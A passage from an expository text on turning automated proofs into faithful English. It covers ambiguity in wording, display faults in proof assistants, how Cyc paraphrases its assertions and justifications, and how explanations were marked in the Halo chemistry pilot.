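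Signposts are a compromise. For example, Felty and Hager's program closes an argument by cases with "in either case". PROVERB's sentence 15 does the same for the choice of u, so one sentence in 15 only closes an assumption.

Sometimes a better order removes the problem. If the text presents every line that does not depend on an assumption before introducing that assumption, readers cannot mistake those lines for its consequences. In the Rex derivation, all the lines except 6 and 8 can go first. But this order may separate statements that belong together, which the local focus is meant to prevent.

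### Lemmas that several steps use

In PROVERB's example, sentences 10, 11 and 13 all depend on "u is in F". A renderer that repeated each premise's proof at every use would prove this three times, and "U is a subset of F" four times. The text would contain 20 derived steps instead of 13. The repetition would also hide that both halves of the proof depend on the same line. If "U is a subset of F" were wrong, a reader might correct one passage and assume that the other still stood.

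The obvious remedy is to prove the lemma once and cite it afterwards, but then the order of the subproofs matters. Suppose a renderer puts the proof of "u is in F" in the subproof about e′, and later moves the subproof about e to the front. The text now cites the lemma before proving it, and the reader cannot rule out a circular argument until the proof appears. Huang's 1989 design avoids this by treating a line as a repetition only if it has already occurred in the chosen order, so the first occurrence always includes the proof.

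A renderer can also move the lemma to the front, with an announcement such as "We first show that u is in F." This adds only a short sentence and makes it clear that more than one part of the proof uses the lemma, but the reader meets the lemma before having any reason to care about it.

### The order of discovery

PROVERB's text runs from assumptions to conclusion, but this order does not show how the prover found the proof. PROVERB's first ordering principle is to follow the prover's own order, but Huang conceded that this information is normally unavailable, so the system guesses which subproofs a person might have planned. The proofs come from a resolution prover and have been converted at least twice.

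Putting the proof into one order loses the connection between each step and the goal it served. It loses no logical dependency, since the finished proof is valid in any of its orders. Sentence 9, that F is a semigroup (a set with an associative multiplication), seems unmotivated because the reader doesn't yet know that the definition of a solution requires it. Announcing the goal first, as in "To show that e′ solves the equation, we need four facts", would explain the purpose of the steps and add about a dozen words for each subproof, but it would not describe the search. A reader who wants to know what the prover tried, and in what order, needs the prover's log, which is usually many times longer than the proof.

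### Refutations told as direct arguments

Turning a refutation into a direct proof changes the order most. For example, the refutation about Rex becomes "Rex is a dog, so Rex is a mammal". The reader can no longer see which steps depended on the negated conclusion.

For most readers a direct proof is an improvement, and the conversion that supplies PROVERB deliberately avoids indirect proofs. But a direct proof doesn't show whether the prover's contradiction depended on the negated conclusion, which can matter to someone maintaining a knowledge base. If the prover reaches a contradiction without using the negated conclusion, the premises contradict each other, and the system could prove anything from them. A text that opens with "Suppose that Rex is not a mammal" and cites that supposition wherever it is used lets the reader notice when no step cites it. This adds an opening sentence, a closing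 sentence and a few references, and every step in between is made under the supposition. A simpler alternative is to print the direct proof with a note stating that the prover found it by refutation and whether the contradiction depended on the negated conclusion.

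## Wording that says more or less than the logic

The last step in rendering a proof is choosing the words, and this can go wrong even if the proof, the selection of lines and their order are all sound. Each formula in a derivation has one exact meaning, but the nearest English sentence may have several, or may suggest something the formula doesn't imply.

| Formula | Natural wording | Wrong reading |
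|---|---|---|
| ∀x (Server(x) → ∃y (Backup(y) ∧ Uses(x, y))) | Every server uses a backup machine | All the servers use the same one |
| ¬(Odd(n) ∧ Prime(n)) | It is not the case that n is odd and n is prime | n is not odd, and it is prime |
| Nimitz ⊆ Carrier | Nimitz is an aircraft carrier | Nimitz is a single ship |
| Mammal(x) → WarmBlooded(x), by default | Mammals are warm-blooded | Every mammal is warm-blooded |
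| P → Q | If the alarm is on, the door is locked | If the alarm is off, the door is unlocked |
| P ∨ Q | The file is encrypted or compressed | The file is not both |
| ∃x (Server(x) ∧ Encrypted(x)) | Some servers are encrypted | Some servers are not |

The sentences about backups, odd primes, Nimitz and mammals are ambiguous, and the wrong reading is one of their literal meanings. The sentences with "if", "or" and "some" are literally correct, but readers infer more than they state.

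### Sentences with more than one literal meaning

The sentence about backups depends on quantifier scope, that is, on whether "every" governs "a" or the other way round. If "every" governs "a", each server may have its own backup. If "a" governs "every", a single machine backs up all the servers, which is a stronger claim:

∃y (Backup(y) ∧ ∀x (Server(x) → Uses(x, y)))

*Enhancing and Evaluating the Grammatical Framework Approach to Logic-to-Text Generation* (Calò, van der Werf and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same ambiguity with "Everyone loves someone". The psychologists Raffray and Pickering studied it in *How Do People Construct Logical Form During Language Comprehension?* by having people match pictures to sentences such as "Every kid climbed a tree".

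Readers who know the subject can often tell which meaning is intended. Nobody takes "Every number is smaller than some number" to mean that a single number exceeds all numbers. Someone reviewing an unfamiliar network lacks this knowledge, and may conclude that one broken machine would leave every server without a backup. Adding the five words "not necessarily the same one" prevents this misreading.

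Readers can also mistake the scope of a negation. The formula about n in the table is true of every number except the odd primes, while the wrong reading is true only of 2. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026), which gives rules for turning formulas into prose, distinguishes the two readings by using "It is not the case that n is odd and prime" for the intended one and "n is not odd and n is prime" for the other. The rules attach "not" to a single predicate wherever possible, partly because the result is shorter.

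"Is a" can express either membership or inclusion. "Rex is a dog" puts one animal in a class, and "a dog is a mammal" puts one class inside a larger one. "Nimitz is an aircraft carrier" can be read either way, because Nimitz is the name of both an American warship and the class of ships built to its design. If every aircraft carrier has a captain, the membership reading implies that the warship has one, and the inclusion reading implies that every ship in the class does.

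The difference also determines which steps are valid. "Rex is a dog" and "a dog is a mammal" together imply that Rex is a mammal. But "Rex is a dog" and "the dog is a species" do not imply that Rex is a species, because a class can belong to a larger category without its members belonging to that category. A renderer that uses "is a" for both relations makes the two arguments look alike. "Every Nimitz-class ship is an aircraft carrier" would be clear, and Cyc can generate precise paraphrases like this as well as terse ones.

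Bare plurals (plurals without "all" or "some") are harder to interpret precisely. "Dogs are mammals" has no exceptions, "dogs have four legs" has a few, and "dogs are barking outside" is about only some dogs. *Logical Form and the Vernacular* (Elugardo and Stainton, 2001) reports an argument by Julius Moravcsik that no single logical form captures everything that follows from a general sentence like "The beaver builds dams".

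A renderer starts from the formula, so it can avoid bare plurals. For the Rex derivation, it can write "all dogs are mammals" for line 2 and "mammals are warm-blooded unless they are exceptional" for line 5. The difference matters for cases like the naked mole-rat, a mammal that barely regulates its own temperature, because one counterexample refutes a universal rule but not a default rule. "Typically" would be a poor alternative for line 5 because it suggests a majority.

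### What readers add

According to a view that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, logical words such as "some" and "or" mean the same in English as in logic, and readers infer any further meaning by assuming that the writer is being cooperative. Grice called these added meanings conversational implicatures. Blochowiak, Castelain and Rodriguez-Villagra (2022) describe this view as one of the prevailing ones in pragmatics, the study of how people interpret language in use.

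Suppose a writer states that some servers are encrypted. A reader assumes that the writer knows the facts and wants to be informative. "All" would have been just as short and more informative, so the writer presumably avoided it for a reason, most likely because some servers are not encrypted. This conclusion isn't part of the literal meaning, because the writer could add "in fact, all of them are" without contradiction.

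The reader's reasoning is sensible for human writers but unreliable for provers. A prover may derive "some servers are encrypted" because the next step needs only one example, without ever testing whether the rest are encrypted. (The formula doesn't even require more than one encrypted server, although the plural suggests it.)

"Or" has a similar problem. Natural deduction includes a rule that derives "A or B" from A alone. A person who knew that a file was encrypted would be unlikely to write "the file is encrypted or compressed", so readers will infer that the proof doesn't establish which is true.

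Readers may even think a true "or" sentence is false. Kuhn's *How to Evaluate Controlled Natural Languages* (2009) describes an experiment in which people judged sentences in a restricted form of English, where "or" officially allows both alternatives. They were right 85% of the time, but many marked one simple, true "or" sentence as false. They may have taken "or" to exclude both, but they did not read it that way in another sentence. Kuhn thought it more plausible that they noticed "and" would have been more accurate. If so, adding "or both" would probably not have helped much.

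"If" in English differs from "if" in logic. In classical logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. "If 4 is odd, then 4 is divisible by 7" is therefore true, though an English reader would look for a connection between being odd and being divisible by 7. Readers also tend to take "if" to mean "if and only if". Mayn and van Deemter (2020), in *Towards Generating Effective Explanations of Logical Formulas*, cite the sentence "If you go to the party, I'll go too", which people take to imply that the speaker will otherwise stay at home.

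Mathematicians add to the confusion by conventionally writing "if" in definitions when they mean "if and only if". A renderer can use "exactly when" for the two-way relation. Logicians use "just in case", but this is a poor choice because it means something different in everyday English and, according to Mayn and van Deemter, gives students of logic particular trouble.

Readers sometimes use what they know about the subject to fill in a premise that the derivation lacks. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) gives an example with two premises, that Jane is out if she is not inside the house, and that she is out. It doesn't logically follow that she is not inside, because the first premise allows her to be both. But people know that she can't be both, so they may well draw that conclusion. If a faulty prover made this inference,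 the English version would hide the error.

*Preventing False Inferences* (Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, 1984) discusses true answers that lead to false inferences. Suppose a user asks whether the system found any reason to treat Rex as exceptional, and the system answers "No". This is true, but it suggests that the system had other information about Rex to check. If the knowledge base contains only the fact that Rex is a dog, a better answer would be "No, but the only information available about Rex is that he is a dog".

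Horacek's program relied on readers' inferences to shorten a text. Here the renderer has to predict such inferences so that it can block them, but blocking all of them would produce clumsy sentences such as "Some, and possibly all, of the servers are encrypted or compressed, or both." It makes more sense to block an inference only if the derivation does not support it and a reader might act on it.

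### Different formulas with the same meaning

Many formulas can share one meaning and still produce different sentences. Shieber (1993), in *The Problem of Logical-Form Equivalence*, considered systems in which a reasoner decides what to convey and a generator finds the words. The generator's grammar pairs each meaning of a sentence with one formula, which Shieber calls its canonical form. The canonical form of "John threw a large red ball" might be:

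∃x (throw(j, x) ∧ large(x) ∧ red(x) ∧ ball(x))

The reasoner may supply the same conditions in a different order, with "ball" before "large" and "red". The meaning is unchanged, but a generator that only looks up canonical forms can't print anything if the grammar pairs no sentence with that order. It needs to find a sentence whose canonical form means the same as the formula it received, which is known as the problem of logical-form equivalence.

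No program can always decide whether two formulas are equivalent in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". A formula is equivalent to "P or not P" exactly when it is true under every interpretation, and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide this for every formula. Equivalence is decidable in propositional logic, which has connectives such as "and" but no quantifiers. Even there, every formula has infinitely many equivalents, so a text generator can't search through them all.

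Logical equivalence is also an imperfect test of whether two formulas mean the same thing. It is too strict to match "Clapton led Derek and the Dominos" with "Clapton was the leader of Derek and the Dominos" without the extra fact that whoever leads a band is its leader. It is too lenient because adding "and either it is raining or it is not" to the first sentence produces a logically equivalent one, though nobody would want a generator to use the two interchangeably.

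Several researchers had claimed to solve the problem by treating fewer formulas as equivalent. Calder, Reape and Zeevat, for example, treated formulas as equivalent only if they differed in the order or grouping of their conditions, but the number of versions still grew factorially. Shieber objected that this approach, taken to its extreme, would count two formulas as equivalent only if they were identical. The generator's task would then be trivial, but the reasoner would have to know which formula the grammar required. Shieber thought the question of what makes two statements mean the same thing was philosophical, and that technology could at best approximate an answer.

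Even logically correct wording can make a proof step look like repetition. Suppose one line is ¬(P ∨ Q) and the next, derived from it, is ¬P ∧ ¬Q. The most natural wording for both is "neither P nor Q", so the text would read "Neither P nor Q. Therefore neither P nor Q." The renderer has to either drop the step or use a clumsier wording for one of the lines.

Choosing the shortest formula doesn't settle the wording either. Calò, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Is Shortest Always Best?*, used an algorithm that finds the shortest equivalents of any propositional formula. Given a ten-symbol formula about two blocks, a and c, it returned several formulas with seven symbols, including these two:

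- (Tet(c) ∧ Tet(a)) → (Large(c) ∨ Large(a))
- (Tet(c) → Large(c)) ∨ (Tet(a) → Large(a))

In English, the upper formula could read "If a and c are both tetrahedra, at least one of them is large," and the lower one "Either c is large if it is a tetrahedron, or a is large if it is a tetrahedron." Each formula is false only when both blocks are tetrahedra and neither is large. But the "either" sentence seems to make a stronger claim, that for one of the blocks, being a tetrahedron guarantees being large.

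### Testing the English

Mayn and van Deemter looked for ambiguity with a parser, a program that works out the possible grammatical structures of a sentence. They started from a formula meaning that x is not a cube and that x is neither smaller than y nor the same shape as y. They produced eight equivalent formulas, translated each into English, and ran the parser on the results. The number of readings per text ranged from one to 11. One text has three readings, partly because "it is not the case that" can apply to "x is smaller than y or x is the same shape as y" or only to "x is smaller than y".

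Mayn and van Deemter didn't test the texts on readers, but they proposed doing so, because a parser can find readings that would never occur to a person, and people can misread a sentence that has only one grammatical structure. They call the second case a "mirage ambiguity". They suspected that "it is not the case that", followed by "x is smaller than y or the same shape as y", might have this effect, with readers applying "not" only to "smaller". The recommended wording about odd primes has the same structure, so people may misread it too.

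In the most natural version found, x is not a cube, is at least as large as y and differs from y in shape. To produce this wording, a program would need the information that "not smaller" means "at least as large", which isn't in the formula.

In a 2022 study, Calò and colleagues asked ten master's students with some training in logic to compare formulas with English translations from a rule-based system by Aarne Ranta. Each student saw 20 of the system's translations and five deliberately wrong ones. The students judged 91% of the system's translations faithful (93% for formulas from a logic course and 88% for random ones).

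According to Calò and colleagues, the translations that students wrongly rejected were ambiguous, and the students had misunderstood them. The researchers concluded that the system was faithful and left faithfulness out of their later evaluation. That is reasonable if a translation counts as faithful when the correct meaning is one of its possible readings. It is less reassuring for someone who depends on the text, since these students misread about one translation in eleven even with the formula in front of them.

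The students also suggested rewording about half of the translations. Many suggestions were clear improvements, such as "Neither b nor d is a tetrahedron" in place of a longer sentence that began "It is not the case that". But one student replaced a sentence meaning that nothing is in the same column as a with "All y's are not in the same column as a". That can also mean that not all y's are in the same column as a, so the correction introduced an ambiguity.

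In the 2023 study, 42 people rated translations for comprehensibility and fluency. Shortening the formula first often helped, and the best-rated combination of methods scored 5.19 out of 7 for comprehensibility. But the raters agreed with each other only weakly, and Calò and colleagues concluded that the shortest formula may not be the best one to translate. Ratings like these measure whether people think they understand a sentence, so someone who confidently misreads it may still give it a high score.

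*How do Quantifiers Affect the Quality of Requirements?* (2020) tested readers' understanding of affirmative and negative wordings of nine quantifiers. Readers made significantly more errors with the negative wording for five of them, which supports removing negations where possible. But they made significantly more errors with the affirmative wording for "more than" and "all but", so a renderer that removed every negation would sometimes make its text harder to understand.

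People also find it difficult to check translations against formulas. In *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language* (Calò, 2026), human annotators used a logic-based scheme to find unsupported content in generated texts, including translations of formulas. Their accuracy was low to modest, depending on the type of text.

### When the prover displays the wrong theorem

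Formal notation can mislead readers too. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) separated two questions about a checked proof. A machine can answer "Is it a theorem?", but a person has to answer "What theorem is it?" from the formal statement and its definitions. The person reads characters on a screen, while the checker works on an internal structure. If the display does not match that structure, the person can misunderstand what was proved even if the checker is perfect.

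Freek Wiedijk named this danger in *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012). A system has the opposite property, Pollack-consistency, if it is "able to correctly parse formulas that it printed itself", according to a definition Kubota quotes in a mailing-list message. If a user copies a displayed theorem back into the system, the system should parse it as the same theorem.

Wiedijk's *Stateless HOL* (2011) describes a version of the proof assistant HOL Light in which users can safely undo definitions. Suppose a user defines a constant X to be 0, which gives the theorem X = 0, and then undoes the definition. The theorem remains valid because internally it still refers to the old constant, and the screen still shows "X = 0". But X is no longer a defined name, so anyone who types the formula in again gets a statement about a variable. Read that way, the theorem on the screen means that every number is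 0.

The logic itself remains consistent, because the system has not proved that every number is 0. Wiedijk thought the problem would probably be easy to fix, for example by printing a label that marks the theorem as obsolete. The ordinary version of HOL Light was already Pollack-inconsistent for other reasons.

Hidden types can have a similar effect. A type in a proof assistant is the kind of thing a symbol stands for, such as a number or a set, and displays often leave types out to save space. A prover can show that there are x and y with x ≠ y if they are numbers. Without the types, the same formula looks like a claim about every type, which is false because some types have only one element. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) gives an example of a pair of constants that must have matching types. Isabelle can print the pair without its types. If it then reads that text back, it lets the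 two types differ, so the expression becomes more general than the original.

In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, Adams lists misinterpreted displays among the realistic reasons to doubt a large formal proof. He designed HOL Zero, a basic prover that avoids these problems by printing just enough type information to make each formula unambiguous. Adams also requires the display to represent the internal formula correctly, a property he calls faithfulness, because a system that printed "true" as "false" and read "false" as "true" would still pass the copy-and-retype test. Kubota recommends that provers both pass this test and be faithful, and notes that Wiedijk and Adams each examined systems by acting as a malicious user.

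Wiedijk's examples show that a reader can be wrong about what a sound prover has proved, not that any prover accepted a false theorem. HOL Zero shows that careful design can remove this risk from the notation, although readers still have to trust the program that prints it. A renderer can avoid the risk by taking its formulas from the prover's internal form. If it used the text on the screen, it might turn the leftover "X = 0" into a fluent sentence about every number.

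Even a perfect display of a theorem doesn't explain the names in it. Flyspeck, the project that formally proved Kepler's conjecture about the densest packing of equal spheres, has a final theorem covering its main text and one group of its calculations. The theorem states that "import_tame_classification" and "the_nonlinear_inequalities" together imply "the_kepler_conjecture". It contains only these three names, so readers have to look up what they mean. Readers also have to notice that the theorem is conditional. The project established the two assumptions separately, one of them in about 600 runs of the proof assistant HOL Light.

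## How Cyc puts its assertions and justifications into English

Readers of the Flyspeck theorem have to look up three names, whereas a proof by Cyc can draw on about 250,000 formal terms. Cyc therefore has its own software for translating terms, statements and whole proofs into English.

Cyc combines a very large store of everyday knowledge with an inference engine, a program that draws conclusions from that knowledge. Doug Lenat began the project in Austin, Texas, in 1984 because existing expert systems lacked common sense. One might, for example, approve a car loan for an 18-year-old who claimed to have held the same job for twenty years. According to *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, by Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, the first two decades of work took about 900 person-years and produced more than 2.2 million facts and rules.

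### What Cyc stores with a statement

Cyc's formal language, CycL, extends first-order logic. In a simple CycL formula, the predicate precedes its arguments. For example, (isa Rex Dog) places Rex in the class of dogs, and (genls Dog Mammal) places the class of dogs inside the class of mammals. Using these and a general axiom about genls, Cyc can derive (isa Rex Mammal). If Cyc treats this as one step, "Rex is a dog, and all dogs are mammals, so Rex is a mammal" is almost a literal translation of its reasoning.

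Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, calls a stored statement an assertion. An assertion has a formula, a truth value, a context and some form of support.

Most assertions are either monotonically true, meaning no later information can overturn them, or true by default. The other three values are unknown, default false and monotonically false. Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006), in *Common Sense Reasoning*, explain that few general statements other than definitions have no exceptions. For instance, people can see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, unless they are heart surgeons. In the Rex derivation, "all dogs are mammals" would be monotonically true, and the rule about warm blood would be true by default.

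Cyc weighs the arguments for and against a statement. If a monotonic rule supports a conclusion and a default rule opposes it, the monotonic rule wins, other things being equal. A text that gives only the winning argument can make a contested conclusion look unopposed.

The context of an assertion is a microtheory, a group of assertions that share background assumptions. Assertions in one microtheory have to be consistent with each other but may contradict those in another.

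Cycorp's glossary describes two kinds of support for an assertion. An asserted argument records which person or application entered the assertion and when, while a deduction records that Cyc inferred it. One assertion can have both. A justification is the list of facts, rules and calculations that support an answer.

### One template, word by word

Cyc produces English using a lexicon and a set of templates. The lexicon links English words to CycL terms, and by 2006 it covered over 20,000 single words, 40,000 phrases and 100,000 proper names. It records, for example, that "tree" is a noun for a kind of plant, and that "eat" is a verb for an eating event, with or without an object.

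Panton and colleagues print the template for the predicate hasDiet, which turns (hasDiet Termite Wood) into "Termites typically eat wood." It has four parts:

| Part of the template | Output |
|---|---|
| Indefinite noun phrase for the first argument | Termites |
| Adverb made from the word "typical" | typically |
| Form of the verb "eat" that agrees with the subject | eat |
| Indefinite noun phrase for the second argument | wood |

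The template contains grammatical instructions as well as words, so it could print "eats" after a singular subject. Replacing Wood with Paper in the formula would automatically change the sentence.

The word "typically" comes from the template, though it looks like a translation of the truth value "default true". The template has slots for the two arguments but none for the truth value, so it would also print "typically" for a monotonically true assertion.

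"Typically" may still be correct if hasDiet means that members of a class usually eat a certain food. The word would then be part of the predicate's meaning, separate from the assertion's truth value. Cyc uses the same English for a monotonically true assertion, which would mean that wood is definitely the termites' usual food, and a default one, which would mean that Cyc may assume so until it learns otherwise.

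A template for some other predicate might turn a default assertion into "Dogs have four legs", with no qualification. Readers who take "typically" as Cyc's regular sign of a default may then conclude that this sentence has no exceptions, and someone with a three-legged dog would think Cyc had made a mistake.

A program could solve this by reading the truth value and adding "by default" wherever it applied. Panton and colleagues give the English for one rule as "By default, presenters at AI conferences are AI researchers." The rule's formula contains only a plain "implies", so "by default" must come from outside it, presumably from the truth value. But for two other rules with the same form, they use the less accurate "probably".

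Cycorp's programming interface can help trace words back to a formula. For each part of a paraphrase that renders an argument, it can record which argument it renders and where its words begin in the sentence. "Termites" would be traced to the first argument and "wood" to the second, but "typically" to neither, so a careful programmer would know to look for that word in the template.

### Terse paraphrases and precise ones

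Cyc can generate either a terse paraphrase, which may be ambiguous, or a more precise one, which may be wordy and stilted. The choice depends on the application.

Two English versions of genls from Panton and colleagues show the difference. "Mercury is an unalloyed metal" has the same ambiguity as "Nimitz is an aircraft carrier" and may make a reader think briefly of the planet. The words "a kind of" avoid the ambiguity in "An AI researcher is a kind of computer scientist".

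The style of a paraphrase can affect whether a proof seems to make sense. Matuszek and colleagues show how to describe in CycL Martin Luther's burning of a papal bull, an official document, in 1520. They represent the fire as destroying a copy of the bull and not the work itself, just as burning a copy of *Moby-Dick* leaves the novel in existence. A terse paraphrase might be "The fire destroyed the papal bull." If a later step relied on the bull existing in 1521, the proof would then appear to contradict itself. Adding "a copy of" to the paraphrase would remove the problem.

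Precise wording works only if readers notice the distinction. *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, by Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues, reports that untrained experts entering knowledge into Cyc generally could not tell statements about a kind from statements about an individual without coaching. For example, "The café sells coffee" can be about cafés in general or about one particular café. The experts were writing statements rather than reading them, but readers of a paraphrase may well have the same difficulty.

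Some concepts also have no natural English name. Witbrock and colleagues had people review sentences that Cyc had generated, and traced most of the unclear ones to mistakes by the generator or to predicates that existed for Cyc's internal purposes. A better template can fix a generator's mistake, but when the predicate is internal, a renderer may have to explain the concept or leave the sentence out.

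### Vampires and the missing context

Panton and colleagues illustrate microtheories with a conversation in which a child asks who Dracula is. The father replies that Dracula is a vampire, but when the child asks whether vampires are real, he says they are not. The first answer is about fiction and the second is about the real world. Cyc can store both without contradiction in separate microtheories.

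A paraphrase of the formulas alone would be:

> Dracula is a vampire. There are no vampires.

This makes Cyc look inconsistent. Printing only the first sentence would be worse, because nothing would alert the reader to the problem. Most people know Dracula is fictional, but they may not recognise a minor character from a novel or a company invented for a training exercise. Adding "in fiction" would be enough here.

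Real-world microtheories cause a subtler version of the problem. One of them, NormalPhysicalConditionsMt, contains the assertion that fluorine is a gas. Everything in it assumes the temperatures and pressures normal at the Earth's surface, so engineers don't have to repeat that condition in every assertion. The condition therefore isn't in the formula, and a template that uses only the formula can't print it. But fluorine is a liquid below about −188 °C. An engineer who read "Fluorine is a gas" in a proof about a tank refrigerated below that temperature would see a false premise, or might not notice that it didn't apply.

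Stating every microtheory's assumptions beside every sentence would make the text unreadable. A renderer could instead state them at the start and again wherever the proof moves to a different microtheory. The proof about the tank would then begin "At normal temperatures and pressures", and the engineer would see immediately that the proof was no use.

### Presenting a whole justification

*Interactive Natural Language Explanations of Cyc Inferences* (Baxter, Shepard and colleagues, 2005) describes how Cyc presents a complete chain of reasoning. Users build a question from English templates, and Cyc tries to deduce an answer, recording the facts, rules and calculations behind each successful proof. Cyc generates the explanation from this record, so it starts from the reasoning Cyc used rather than a reconstruction.

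If deduction fails, Cyc turns to abduction, which means filling gaps in an argument with plausible conjectures. Panton and colleagues give an example in which the question is who presented at AAAI-05, an AI conference. Cyc has the default rule that presenters at AI conferences are AI researchers, and it has a record that a certain employee of Cycorp is an AI researcher. By working backwards through the rule, it arrives at the conjecture that this employee presented there. A careless renderer could make this look like a proof:

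> By default, presenters at AI conferences are AI researchers. AAAI-05 was an AI conference, and this employee is an AI researcher. So this employee presented at AAAI-05.

The argument is invalid because many AI researchers did not present at the conference. In the system that Baxter and colleagues describe, an answer that depends on conjectures is provisional, and the user can confirm or deny each conjecture within the explanation. The program that explained why John was old had no such safeguard, and it reported "John is not Tibetan" as fact although no one had checked.

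Asking users to confirm Cyc's conjectures is a safeguard only if they know the answer. Someone who confirms a conjecture because it sounds likely is also guessing. The safeguard may not cover default reasoning either. The assumption that Rex is not exceptional does not come from abduction, so Cyc might not ask the user to confirm it.

Baxter and colleagues also have Cyc link to outside sources where it can. These links matter because some of Cyc's facts come from automatic reading of web pages. Panton and colleagues report that in early trials only about half of the sentences gathered this way were correct, even after automatic checks. One misreading of a page about machine translation produced the claim that Lenat was a paramedic. A later check caught the error. If it had survived, a faithful explanation would have repeated it in good English, but a reader who followed the link would have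 seen that the page did not support the claim.

Cyc also reasons about its proofs to decide how to present them. This is especially important for Cyc because its designers set out to record what writers normally leave unsaid. To conclude that Lincoln was not president two months after his assassination, a program needs the premises that a president has to be alive and that people who die stay dead, which human writers would never mention. A complete proof by Cyc is therefore likely to contain far more obvious premises than a mathematical proof of the same length, and printing them all would make the interesting ones hard to find.

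Panton and colleagues print part of the proof with which Cyc answers the question "Can the Earth run a marathon?" The proof that the Earth can't do so rests on a more general proof that inanimate objects can't. A short version in English might be:

> The Earth cannot run a marathon, because it is an inanimate object, and inanimate objects cannot run marathons.

The general statement belongs in a faithful text because Cyc derived it, whereas the reasoner in the Rex example never derived a general rule about warm-blooded dogs. Few readers will want to know why inanimate objects can't run marathons, but someone who maintains the knowledge base might, for example if Cyc also denied that a robot could run one.

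How much of its argument a system volunteers could depend on how certain the answer is. Panton and colleagues suggest this for a travel assistant working out the date of a conference. The assistant should give its argument unprompted if the date is a guess, but only on request if the date is definite. This is a sensible rule for any renderer, since readers have most reason to check the least certain steps.

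### Options for displaying a proof

A Java programming interface that Cycorp published in the late 2010s shows how this kind of presentation works in software. It represents an explanation as a "proof view", a tree with the answer at the root and its supports on the branches. Each node can supply both a CycL formula and a version for display, which may be in English. A programmer can ask for:

- a summary, the details, or a linear version of the proof
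- a particular subject context and a particular language context
- record-keeping information about the assertions
- the "Cyclists" behind the assertions, which is Cycorp's name for the people who enter them

Each node also has a recommendation on whether to open it when the proof first appears. The documentation suggests showing the root and only the branches Cyc recommends opening. Users can open the others themselves.

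A display like this lets a customer read only the summary and an engineer follow one branch down to the name of the person who entered a rule. It also preserves dependencies better than a paragraph can, because each statement stays attached to the ones that support it.

Readers who don't suspect an exception won't open the branch that contains it, which is a problem with any explanation that shows details only on request. The recommendation therefore has much the same effect as omitting a line from a printed text, although the reader can still open the branch.

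The interface has a command to fetch the *first* proof of an answer, which implies that an answer can have several. A false premise in one proof refutes that proof, but another may still support the answer. A text that presents a single proof should at least mention that others exist.

OpenCyc, the free version of Cyc, does not support these explanations, so outside researchers could not use it to test how well the proof views matched Cyc's reasoning.

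### The Halo pilot

The most thorough published comparison of Cyc's explanations with those of rival systems comes from the Halo pilot, a six-month project that Paul Allen's company Vulcan organised and paid for. Vulcan's long-term aim was to build a "Digital Aristotle", a program that could answer questions across the sciences and explain its answers.

Cycorp and Ontoprise, a German software company, each entered a team, and SRI International, a Californian research institute, led a third with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin. Each team had four months to encode 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. Vulcan then locked the systems away and released an examination of 100 new questions, modelled on the Advanced Placement tests that American high-school students take for college credit. The teams translated the questions into their formal languages, and the fluent-student test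 of fidelity applied to these translations.

The examination had 50 multiple-choice questions, 25 that required detailed answers and 25 free-form questions. Many had several parts, which made 168 gradable components. Even multiple-choice answers needed an explanation in English. Three chemistry professors marked every component independently, giving 0, half a point or 1 point for the correctness of the answer, with the explanation scored separately on the same scale.

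All three systems computed their explanations from a record of the proof, but they did so differently.

SRI had an engineer write English text for the rules. Each text had an opening, a list of facts to explain, and a closing. To explain the concentration of ions in a sodium hydroxide solution, for example, the program printed an opening sentence about strong electrolytes, explained why sodium hydroxide is one, and closed with the figure of 1.00 molar. Writing the English took about 3 of the team's 28 person-months.

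Ontoprise ran its inference engine twice. The first run answered the question and recorded the rules and values it had used. The second applied 138 explanation rules to that record. Each explanation rule attached a hand-written template to a rule from the first run. For a 0.2 molar acid solution with a pH of 3, the system printed the equation for the acid's dissociation constant, substituted the numbers and calculated 5 × 10⁻⁶.

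Cycorp generated its English justifications automatically from the proof. Cyc could already put any step into words, so the team spent much of its effort on filters to remove the unimportant ones. The filters didn't remove enough. When a calculation involved a lot of arithmetic, Cyc explained every operation, and some of its justifications ran to more than 16 pages.

Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, who built the SRI system, give the overall scores in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (2004). The last column shows each explanation score divided by the correctness score.

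| Team | Correctness | Explanation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% | 0.73 |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% | 0.73 |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% | 0.65 |

SRI's correctness score was equivalent to a 3 on the five-point Advanced Placement scale, enough for credit at some leading universities. Its explanations scored highest on the multiple-choice questions (51%) and lowest on the free-form ones (22%).

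The three professors judged SRI's explanations the best and found Cyc's English the least comprehensible. They rarely found errors in Cyc's explanations. Their usual complaint was that the important chemistry was hard to find among trivial steps. According to UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, some professors applied stricter standards than others, but all three ranked the systems in the same order.

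The 12-point gap between SRI's and Cycorp's explanation scores exaggerates the difference in their English. Professors rarely gave points for explaining a wrong answer, and Cyc had fewer right answers. It lost some points on multiple-choice questions where it could not prove any option correct. It tried to rule options out instead, and if several remained, it gave more than one letter and scored nothing. If Cycorp had earned explanation points at SRI's rate for each point of correctness, it would have scored about 27% instead of 24%, so the explanations themselves account for only roughly a quarter of the gap.

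### What the professors could not see

According to UT-Austin, an explanation had to be correct, coherent, logical and succinct to get full marks. An explanation can meet all four requirements without matching the derivation. The professors had printouts of the questions, answers and explanations, but not the proofs. If an explanation gave a sound textbook argument where the proof had used a faulty rule, they had no way to detect the substitution and would have had good reason to give full marks.

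In at least one kind of case, the marking worked against faithfulness. Barker and colleagues report that the professors found some explanations too shallow, for example when the system looked up a stored equilibrium constant and the explanation did not show how to derive it. Adding a derivation would have improved the chemistry but misrepresented what the program did, since it had not derived the constant.

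SRI's method also allowed the text to differ from the proof. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that their software did not ensure that the English matched the formal rule, so the engineer had to make sure it did. Swartout found the same weakness in canned text. The facts an explanation cited to support a result also did not have to be the ones the program had used to derive it. Barker and colleagues still considered many of the explanations correct and appropriate, and there is no evidence that the system often misreported its reasoning.

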